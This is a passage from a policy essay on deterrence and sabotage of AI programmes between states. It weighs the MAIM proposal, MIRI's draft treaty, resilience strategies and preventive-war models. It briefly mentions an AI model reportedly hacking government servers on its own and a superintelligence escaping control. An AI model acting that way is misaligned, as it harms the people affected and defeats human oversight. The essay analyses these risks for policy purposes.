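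Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can begin with what states can do alone, such as spying, and verification can follow. This breaks the circle if the spying is good enough. Abecassis also notes that automated research might finish before a rival could react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If it is faster, they suggest that inspections could support earlier red lines. Abecassis would also draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. But he wants to forestall advanced AI altogether, which is not MAIM's aim.

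### Why delay could lead to punishment

Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay a rival's AI programme, since developers can go back to a saved copy of the model. This matters more than any other step in the argument for whether attacks would stay limited, because deterrence by denial has to make failure very likely, and a state that hopes to dominate the world will accept a delay. The attacker would then have to rely on threats of punishment, which strategists often consider less stable than denial. These would include threats to attack assets unrelated to AI or even to start a general war.

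Better security could have the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect major AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because developers could use many AI systems to fix bugs. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret project was inside.

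This is why states are supposed to leave their data centres exposed under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate has revealed hostile intentions. Some of their critics, including Mazarr, favour resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes to deter conflict by making the American AI industry better able to survive attack. A government could therefore harden its data centres to prevent conflict, and its rival could treat that as a reason to strike.

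Hendrycks and Khoja implicitly concede some of the danger that sabotage would lead to punishment. They write that if a rival defies several rounds of sabotage, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these are, but the top stage of MAIM's own ladder is broader hostilities. They disagree with Abecassis mostly about how often a conflict would get that far. He thinks a highly motivated state would keep going, and they think it would back down.

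Abecassis's own essay also contains some evidence against him. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both continued more slowly. He calls this a stable dynamic. The exercises fit his view that sabotage only delays, but they suggest that governments might tolerate delay for some time instead of moving on to punishment.

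Delay might even be enough for a state that only wants to avoid falling far behind. A state six months behind could draw level if it held the leader back by six months. But the leader would have every reason to retaliate in kind, which would restore the original gap. In a comment on a later review by Delaney, one reader argued that such exchanges help by giving an angry government an outlet, because those who want a wider war must also win the argument against colleagues who would simply continue with cyber operations. That seems plausible for quiet attacks on software, but those colleagues would find it much harder to prevail after an attack that killed people.

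### Vague red lines and small attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja are most persuasive on red lines, where they argue that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. Their essay notes that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Courts also enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable" without defining every case.

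Delaney, who criticised MAIM with Peter Wildeford in April 2025, gives this argument a good deal of weight in his review of the debate that December. He points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

Deterrence therefore does not always need a precise line. But in these examples a cautious government can easily stay away from the line by keeping its aircraft at home and leaving foreign power grids alone. An AI company gets closer to fully automated research by doing its normal work a little better each year, and to keep well clear it might have to give up some of the ordinary progress that MAIM is supposed to permit. Vagueness also does not help prevent inadvertent escalation, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that a threshold such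 as "AGI" would be too vague.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in the worst case, a state can use a small attack to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney agrees that states can communicate through gradual escalation. He expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone considered something worse. This is an important reason to think that sabotage could stay limited, since small attacks could prevent larger ones if each side learns from them what the other will not tolerate.

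The victim can only learn this if it knows that an attack took place, who was responsible and what they objected to. An attacker must therefore give up some secrecy to send a message, perhaps by explaining itself through a private channel. Even then, a victim that recovers within weeks may conclude instead that its rival can't do much harm, and it will certainly repair the weakness that let the attacker in. The next attack would have to be more severe to get the message across.

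### A decisive lead, retaliation and attribution

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether superintelligence would give one country a decisive lead. When they wrote, they put China about six months behind the United States, saw no sudden jump in AI capabilities, and thought China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. They add that nuclear powers could protect their weapons well enough to keep a credible deterrent. Mazarr similarly expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others.

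Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. If it made progress ten times as fast, a country that started six months early would gain five years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival began. The rival would still be six months behind on the calendar, and neither side has shown what the leader could do to it in that time.

Wildeford and Delaney's objection weakens MAIM as a forecast, but if they are right, sabotage is also less likely to spread, because no state would need to risk a war to prevent its own defeat. The danger would come from a government wrongly believing that a decisive lead existed.

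Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government can see nuclear missiles coming, knows who fired them, and can be confident that its own weapons will survive and reach their targets. They doubt that any of this holds for AI, since a state could hide a project, an attack on it might fail, and an AI system could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are requirements for retaliation, which MAIM does not depend on. A project's owner, they argue, has reason to fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was behind it.

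This is a good answer to what deters a project before an attack, but it does not settle what happens afterwards, when the victim has to decide whom to blame. Blaming the wrong country could draw one that had done nothing into the conflict. The decision may get harder as AI systems act more independently. In September 2026, during a visit by China's president to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert, took the incident as a warning that an AI system could start a war nobody wanted. A government that traced such an intrusion to a foreign model would still have to find out whether any person had ordered it.

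Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the victim can try to deter sabotage by threatening to respond on a much larger scale. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and choose not to sabotage the American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that vague threats work. But if that policy deters attacks on power grids, it may also deter attacks on data centres, which would make the threat of sabotage much weaker.

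The leading state therefore has a motive to refuse in advance to limit its response to sabotage, since promising to do so would make an attack less risky for its rival. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits itself to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and hides its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. A commenter defending MAIM under their essay accepts that a state might well choose such a threat, but calls it destabilising. Missiles add to the danger because, as Delaney notes in his later review, China apparently has no way to launch a long-range conventional strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear.

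Delaney's review also gives rough odds, starting with a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates put the whole sequence that MAIM predicts at about 25 per cent. They also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Sabotage would be most likely to spread in those cases, though not all of them would end in war, since the United States might repair the damage and carry on.

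### Peace or an unmanaged race

Much of this debate goes wrong because the two sides compare MAIM with different things. The RAND critics compare it with a peace in which states do not attack each other's data centres. A policy of sabotage looks reckless by that standard, and Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a secretive race in which frightened states attack without warning, so shared red lines and inspections look like an improvement. They say that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence.

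Disagreement over who is the aggressor could widen a conflict, because both governments would feel entitled to hit back. Today most people see training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the victim's view has to change as well as the attacker's, and the public would see no excuse for an attack made before then.

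Their reply is also a little generous to MAIM, because they credit it with the calming effect of its proposals but blame the race for the attacks. That is fair for inspections, which could calm any race, but less fair for the threat of sabotage, which is the core of MAIM and might lead to attacks that would not otherwise happen.

Comparing MAIM with an unmanaged race requires estimates of how likely an attack is under each, and how likely an attack is to spread. Nobody in the debate has produced real estimates, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose an unmanaged race has a 20 per cent chance of an attack, and half of all attacks spread. The risk of a wider conflict is then 10 per cent. Suppose MAIM makes sabotage more acceptable and doubles the chance of an attack to 40 per cent. If its safeguards mean that only one attack in five spreads, the risk falls to 8 per cent. If one in three spreads,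 it rises to about 13 per cent. MAIM's supporters would add that deterrence should make attacks rarer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence and a race both raise the risk of escalation, and that they cannot tell which is worse.

Mazarr, at least, has a reason for comparing sabotage with peace. He thinks peace is a realistic alternative because AI progress will be gradual, so leaders will face no single moment at which they must attack or lose. If progress is sudden, that peace may not last whatever doctrine governments adopt, and the relevant comparison is with an unmanaged race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would compare both with a third possibility, an enforceable agreement between the rivals, which they think probably wouldn't raise the risk of military escalation.

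## The case for using force only under an agreement, and the case for renouncing it

An enforceable agreement would remove much of the reason for sabotage, but its members would still need a way to deal with a state that broke it. Some of MAIM's critics would allow attacks on data centres only to enforce a ban that the attackers also obey. Others want the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes at all, and to protect those programmes in case the promise is broken.

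### Force as the enforcement of a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known proposal for enforcement in a 2023 TIME article, which called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated it, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that Abecassis quotes in his essay for MIRI. This sounds more violent than MAIM, but Yudkowsky would have states agree on rules first, whereas MAIM starts with threats between rivals that are still developing AI, in the hope that the threats will produce rules. A state that bombs a rival's data centre while expanding its own will convince few people that it acted for everyone's safety, but the claim is more credible from a state that has stopped its own largest projects.

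Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, at chip-making and the concentration of computing power, and these would suit such a moratorium. A red line at fully automated AI research would come very late, because a company might be using AI to write ordinary software, which everybody accepts, shortly before it has a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Outsiders can monitor chips and data centres more easily than AI research, and a violation of the earlier lines would leave more time for a measured response. Abecassis accepts that these lines would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

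He and three colleagues at MIRI have since turned the idea into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ by their figures, so the ban would have covered it. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

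The draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such improvements make it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently, and a treaty that limited only the size of training runs would have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs a prohibited 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

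The major powers may never sign such an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two states each choose between pausing and racing, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to overtake it.

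A simplified calculation with invented odds shows what enforcement could add. In it, winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one cheats, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, but 15 per cent of such wins end in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 0.68 minus 0.12 times the harm from a catastrophe, so a state will cheat unless it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.5 times as bad as winning would be good. If inspections and the threat of attack cut the cheat's chance of winning back to 50 per cent, cheating is worth at most 0.425, which is less than pausing is worth, even to a government with no fear of catastrophe.

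### Why an agreed strike might be easier to read

Article XII of the draft allows what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must also come after other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations (UN) Security Council.

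In the hypothetical attack on country A's training run, A could not tell what country B intended. Under the draft agreement, A would know before any attack that its run was over a numerical limit. B would probably have raised a formal concern, which A would have had 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to explain. Inspectors might have demanded entry within 24 hours. When B attacked, it would have to publish a statement naming its targets and committing it to stop under stated conditions. The draft also forbids members to use an attack as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. A's generals would therefore have much less reason to put their forces on alert.

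Members would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to retaliate. A government seems unlikely to keep this promise just after a foreign air force has bombed it, especially if it signed believing that only other countries would be targets. The promise could matter more to the violator's allies. If they had signed too, they would have a respectable reason to stay out, which would make horizontal escalation less likely.

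Some ambiguity would remain, because the attacker may delay its public statement until security permits, and until then covert sabotage would look much as it does now. Under the draft's definitions, members assume that any unauthorised work over the numerical limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. That would save a lot of argument in a crisis, but it would also put a company that merely repeated DeepSeek's work in the same legal category as one on the verge of superintelligence. Until the treaty's governing council reviewed the attack, only the attacker would judge whether it was proportionate.

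Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an internationally agreed halt, but not in a standoff based on sabotage. The low rating seems reasonable if nearly everyone obeys the halt, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if a powerful state broke the agreement.

### Violators that an agreement would struggle to contain

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Protective Actions: Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspections, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, faced UN sanctions instead, which Scher and colleagues concede were not enough to stop it.

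A nuclear-armed violator could threaten to answer an air strike with a nuclear one, whatever the treaty said. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and a government that shared this view might accept a large risk of retaliation. But the violator presumably disagrees, or it would not be building the system. It would understand from the treaty exactly what the attacker wanted and might still think the attack outrageous.

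The problem is worst if the violator is the United States or China. They would be the initial members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and the Council acts only by consensus, so a suspected government could block both an inspection and a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft therefore lets a member attack on its own evidence and has the Council review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could then block a finding that it had gone too far. The two nuclear powers would be judging each other much as they would under MAIM, although they would have an agreed limit to refer to. Scher and colleagues mention a safer option, a permanent version of the off-switch suggested in the MAIM proposal, but leave it out of the draft.

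The two countries could not rely on the UN Security Council either, since both have a veto, as do Russia, Britain and France. Under the draft, members would usually appeal to the Security Council before using force, but they would not need its permission. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they think may have to cover pre-emptive action because the threat could develop so fast. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a state training a model has not attacked anyone. Most Protective Actions would be preventive, and many governments would probably call them illegal.

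States that never signed would have a further complaint, because Article XII applies to them anyway. It also applies to members that leave, which must give a year's notice and surrender or disable their large chip clusters before leaving. To outsiders, the agreement might look like two superpowers claiming the right to bomb any state that declined to join. Some states would surely decline, just as India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons.

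Still, an agreement might do most to prevent a wider war if the violator were a small state that had not joined it. Without an agreement, an American strike on a data centre in a country friendly to China could lead to a confrontation between the United States and China. If both powers had endorsed the rule and seen the evidence of a violation, the small state would have no powerful country to turn to for help.

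### A promise not to attack

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He does not expect the promise to achieve much alone, because the two governments trust each other too little. Under his proposal, the United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing in AI, so that it never fell decisively behind.

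The most important part of his plan is resilience. The United States would make its AI infrastructure so hard to destroy that no one would try, partly by hiding it, dispersing it and building in spare capacity. It would also strengthen the rest of society by greatly improving cybersecurity and preparing to run essential services when some systems have failed.

Resilience makes false alarms less dangerous. A resilient government that suspects a Chinese breakthrough but has poor evidence can wait, because it expects to survive the consequences. MAIM and an enforced halt both put pressure on governments to act before they are sure. Mazarr also thinks that most of the danger will come from separate incidents, such as a terrorist making a pathogen with AI's help or an AI system causing harm on its own. Few of these would come from a rival great power, so bombing its data centres would not prevent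 them.

Frelinger and Mueller add a military element to resilience. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would also develop ways to counter the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down. They model the strategy on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

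The main objection to renouncing attacks is that a rival might lose control of its AI. Burying data centres and backing up models would not protect a country from a superintelligence that had escaped from somebody else's data centre. MIRI considers this the central danger, and a government that had promised not to attack could not use force to stop it as it grew. Mazarr's resilience programme includes work on AI alignment and control, and he wants the two countries to coordinate on risks that both fear. But neither measure would stop a reckless project in a country that ignored the advice.

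Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate with "a wide range of tools" if the promise fails, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. This could well deter a first attack, but it would not do much to keep the conflict narrow if one came anyway, because the retaliation need not stop at AI programmes.

### How a leading state could prove its restraint

Even if the leading state promises not to attack a rival's data centres, the rival still doesn't know what the leader will do once it has finished its own project. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call such a threat trampling. If China expected to be trampled, it might attack first and accept the risk of nuclear war.

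Statements alone are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals. They distinguish four kinds by when the United States would incur the cost and whether the cost would depend on its later conduct. Their examples of sunk and instalment costs come from research on how states show they are willing to fight.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | A lost reputation may matter little to a dominant power |
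| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | The sum may look trivial once AI has made the country rich |

A government can't prove that it is peaceful by incurring sunk costs. Peaceful and aggressive governments both want to avoid a Chinese attack, and an aggressive one wants to avoid it more because it expects to become dominant. It will therefore accept any cost that a peaceful government would accept, and break its word later.

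The other two signals do penalise a state that breaks its promise, but they face what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may not restrain a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. In their model, tying hands works only if the penalty is at least as large as everything an aggressive government would gain from dominance. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which American intentions may change because a sincere president leaves office or because absolute power changes the people who hold it.

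Patell and Guest express the effect of changing intentions in a formula. Let p be the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive, V the harm to China of being trampled, and c the harm to China of a preventive war. China holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. If the harm from war would be 10 and the harm from being trampled 100, China attacks once it puts the chance of a change above 10 per cent. This assumes China is certain that the United States will gain the power to trample it. If China thought there was only a one-in-four chance of that, it could tolerate a risk of up to 40 per cent. Patell and Guest therefore find restraint much more feasible while rivals are unsure, and they accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced of both American dominance and American hostility.

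They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to use them even if the United States ordered them to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes controls built into chips that could support similar assurances, such as a guarantee that a state's AI would not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Another possibility is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack.

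Such a guarantee would solve both problems if it worked, since it would bind even an aggressive future government. But nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. China would also have to confirm that no secret system existed without the safeguards. And an AI that never designed a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that lacked the guarantee.

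The United States could take more modest measures soon. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and give Congress more say over the use of force. Even these measures need careful design. For example, one past bill would have required consultation with Congress before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

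One idea for keeping a conflict narrow is a form of escrow. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. Other states could then disable part of the American AI programme without attacking American soil. Patell and Guest admit that such schemes are far outside normal policy, and that an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force.

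### Whether to harden data centres

Mazarr would harden the buildings that Hendrycks and colleagues want to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja regard hardening, when combined with a refusal to negotiate, as a sign of hostility.

Both sides cite Cold War precedents. MAIM's proponents point to the ABM Treaty, which limited missile shields, and Mazarr points to weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on hidden submarines. Both precedents are sound, but which one fits a data centre better depends on what the data centre is used for. If it mainly supports the economy and ordinary defence, protecting it is like hiding a submarine, and the rival loses only the option of attacking it, which it should not want. If it is about to produce a way of disarming the rival, protecting it is more like building a missile shield. One data centre may do both kinds of work, and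 its owner and its rival are likely to disagree about which matters more.

Dispersal should make attacks rarer, because an attacker would need to hit many sites to achieve anything. But for the same reason, any attack that did happen would be larger and harder to recognise as limited. Concealment has a similar drawback, since an attacker that has to guess is more likely to hit the wrong building. The period when sites are being dispersed or concealed is also risky, because a rival can see that its chance to act is disappearing.

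Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but also to conceal parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other and would have to rely more on promises that Mazarr himself thinks are too weak to settle the matter.

MIRI's draft is closer to MAIM on this point. Members would put their large chip clusters in monitored facilities and agree not to hide relevant activity from one another's satellites and other sensors. Scher and colleagues also advise governments against building covert data centres now, because these would make a later agreement harder, but they want better security against terrorists and rogue states.

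This leaves some room for compromise. A state could guard its models against theft and keep spare capacity for hospitals and banks, while telling its rivals where its largest data centres are and what they do. Neither camp should find that very alarming. But the compromise has limits, because the spare data centre that keeps a hospital running could also take over an interrupted training run.

### How suddenly advanced AI would confer power

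Resilient Equilibrium depends on AI progressing gradually, as Mazarr expects. He thinks many of superintelligence's advantages will also take years to become tangible, because people must still validate discoveries and manufacture products. Resilient Equilibrium also depends on leaders sharing these expectations. In February 2026 Mazarr judged that neither American nor Chinese officials expected a sudden defeat, but he accepted that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

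*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the opposite. In its model, the first state to build an AGI that it controls dominates its rival in every domain, and the loser has no credible means of retaliation. If that is right, resilience won't save the loser, and a promise of restraint protects it only as long as the winner chooses to keep it. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a similar split among economic forecasts. In some, rivals invest and imitate until an early lead erodes, while in others the leader entrenches itself so well that they never catch up.

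MIRI's case for a halt requires that the danger could arrive with little warning. It does not require one state to gain power suddenly, since MIRI fears that nobody would control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that automated research might lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They therefore set their limit below the computation that leading models were already using in 2025. If each step towards danger were slow and visible, governments could wait much longer before stopping, and a threat to bomb data centres over such small training runs would be hard to justify. Their plan also depends on advanced AI continuing to need many specialised chips, because otherwise there would be no obvious facility to inspect or attack.

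MAIM requires AI to confer power fast enough for a rival to fear a decisive defeat, but slowly enough for the rival to notice the project and disable it in time. The restraint that Patell and Guest propose is most credible if any American advantage would be temporary, because the United States would then have to keep its promise only until others caught up. Frelinger and Mueller intend their strategy to work however AI develops, but new defences take time to build, and a sudden breakthrough might not leave enough.

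Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause would be stable under a wider range of conditions if the winner's advantage were smaller. In the earlier calculation, a state would cheat unless it thought catastrophe at least 1.5 times as bad as winning was good. That figure would fall to 0.75 if the loser kept 30 per cent of the winner's benefits instead of nothing. Gradual change would therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also make one seem less urgent.

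The two governments may have different expectations of how AI will progress. If one expects gradual progress and its rival expects a sudden leap, the first will keep building and protecting data centres with no thought of conquest, while the second will see preparations for a bid for dominance that it may soon be unable to stop.

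## Whether a narrow attack would achieve enough for both sides to stop there

A state that expects to lose its power to stop a rival has a reason to act while it still can, even if the rival has no plans for conquest. Political scientists have long studied this as a cause of war between rising and declining states, and their theory explains fairly well why a government might attack an AI programme. It gives less reason to hope that the conflict would end there, because an attack on a data centre usually only delays the change the attacker fears.

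### Why promises fail when power is shifting

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Each side keeps secrets about its strength and resolve and has reason to bluff, so they may misjudge each other. Even if they see a settlement that suits both, they may be unable to trust each other to keep it.

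This inability to make a binding promise, called the commitment problem, is most dangerous when one state is growing stronger. The rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*.

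In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria-Hungary's, and nobody could have enforced a promise of restraint. Beijing could likewise be certain that Washington would never use superintelligence to attack China, and still expect worse terms on trade, Taiwan and everything else the two countries dispute.

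A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when this fear is strong enough to cause a war. Each year, two states divide a prize worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability p₁, but next year, after power has shifted, it would win with probability p₂. The winner of a war takes the whole prize every year from then on. Fighting does the declining state harm equal to c years' worth of the prize, and it values next year's prize at δ times this year's. After the shift, its rival concedes only a share p₂ of each year's prize, which is what the declining state could expect to win by fighting.

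If the declining state fights now, it can expect p₁/(1 − δ) − c. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, and after that it can expect δp₂/(1 − δ). It therefore prefers war if:

p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

Take δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, which makes the right-hand side 0.12. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.41 and it goes to war. If its chance will only fall to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095 and it keeps the peace. (Next year's war would also be costly, so the rival could get away with conceding slightly less than p₂. Allowing for this lowers 0.12 to about 0.10 and changes neither result.)

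These numbers make war look too easy because they set its cost very low. At δ = 0.9, the future prizes are worth 10 in total, so a cost of 0.2 is only 2 per cent of what the states are fighting over. If war cost more than 3.1, the declining state would keep the peace even if its chance of winning were about to fall to 0.1. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely cost each of them more than that. The theory therefore predicts peace between them as long as open war is the only way to stop the shift. Sabotage is tempting because it seems to offer much of the benefit of war at a cost closer to 0.2.

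The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.04 a year. In the first year the left-hand side is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.46, or 0.086, and it gets smaller every year after that. Because it never reaches 0.12, the rival can always avoid war by offering a larger share of the current prize. If the same fall happened in a single year, the left-hand side would exceed 0.12 and the result would be war.

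A sudden shift in power can also occur when neither state is growing. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Robert Powell's finding that an advantage in striking first creates the same problem. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a large and rapid loss of power. The advantage in striking first should matter less for AI programmes than for nuclear missiles, because disabling a data centre normally leaves the victim's cyber forces and missiles intact, so the victim can still retaliate. The exception would be a victim whose best cyberweapons depended on models running in that data centre.

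How far AI would shift power is disputed, and Fearon himself is sceptical. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even AGI would not let a state reliably escape an enemy's ability to destroy its cities. A country without AGI could use missiles, or smuggle nuclear weapons into cities in advance. It would remain dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over vital interests. If he is right, the example with p₂ = 0.45 is more realistic than the one with p₂ = 0.1. But leaders will act on their own estimates of p₂, which may differ from his.

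### When an attack only buys time

In Fearon's model, a war settles the dispute permanently. Sabotage leaves both states standing, and the rival's power will start to grow again once it has made repairs. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that the theory explains why states start fighting over a shift in power, but not how fighting could solve the problem unless it destroys one of them. Even a war may fail to remove the cause of the conflict, and a narrow attack is less likely to remove it than a war is.

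The attacker might still consider a delay worthwhile. Suppose it now gets half of each year's prize and expects to get a tenth after the shift. Postponing the shift by a year is then worth 0.4 of a year's prize. If the attack has a 5 per cent chance of starting a wider war, it is worth the risk as long as the attacker would lose less than 8 times a year's prize in that war. For a three-month delay, which is worth only 0.1, the limit falls to 2. For a two-year delay, which is worth about 0.76, it rises to about 15, more than all the future prizes put together. These figures leave out the cost of the attack itself, but they show why a government might reject sabotage that would achieve little, yet risk an attack that it expected to cause a long delay.

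The attacker also has to attack more often if each attack causes only a short delay. The table is based on the assumptions that the attacker wants to hold its rival back for five years and that each attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of widening the conflict.

| Delay from each attack | Attacks needed | Chance that at least one widens the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 64% |
| 6 months | 10 | 40% |
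| 1 year | 5 | 23% |
| 2½ years | 2 | 10% |

The risk from each attack would probably depend on the attacks before it. If the two governments got used to sabotage and the risk halved each time, starting from 5 per cent, ten attacks would carry a total risk of about 10 per cent. If instead the victim repaired its weaknesses, so that each attack had to be harsher than the last, and the risk rose by one percentage point each time from 1 to 10 per cent, the total would be about 43 per cent. Nobody has the data to say which is more realistic, but a government that approves one attack because the risk is only 5 per cent should ask how many more it will have to approve.

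A long campaign of sabotage might also make war seem the less costly option. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953. He expected the United States to be able to deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the example, a state that spent 0.4 every year on disabling its rival's AI programme would spend the equivalent of 4 in the long run. A war that cost 3 and was certain to end the rivalry would then seem preferable, though few wars are certain to do that.

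Whether a delay is enough depends on what happens during it and, to a large extent, on the attacker's motive. If the attacker fears that its rival will lose control of an AI system, it needs time for researchers to learn how to control such systems or for governments to agree on limits. It does not need its own programme to advance. If the victim retaliates by disabling the attacker's data centres, the attacker has still achieved most of what it wanted and can stop there.

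An attacker that fears domination needs to catch up. Delaying its rival helps only if its own programme keeps going, which gives the rival a reason to attack that programme. After an equal exchange the attacker is as far behind as before, and it will be tempted to try again. Two governments that mainly feared losing control of AI could therefore end a round of sabotage more easily than two that mainly feared each other. Most governments would probably have both fears, though, and the victim might not believe an attacker's claim to be worried only about safety.

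### How quickly a programme could recover

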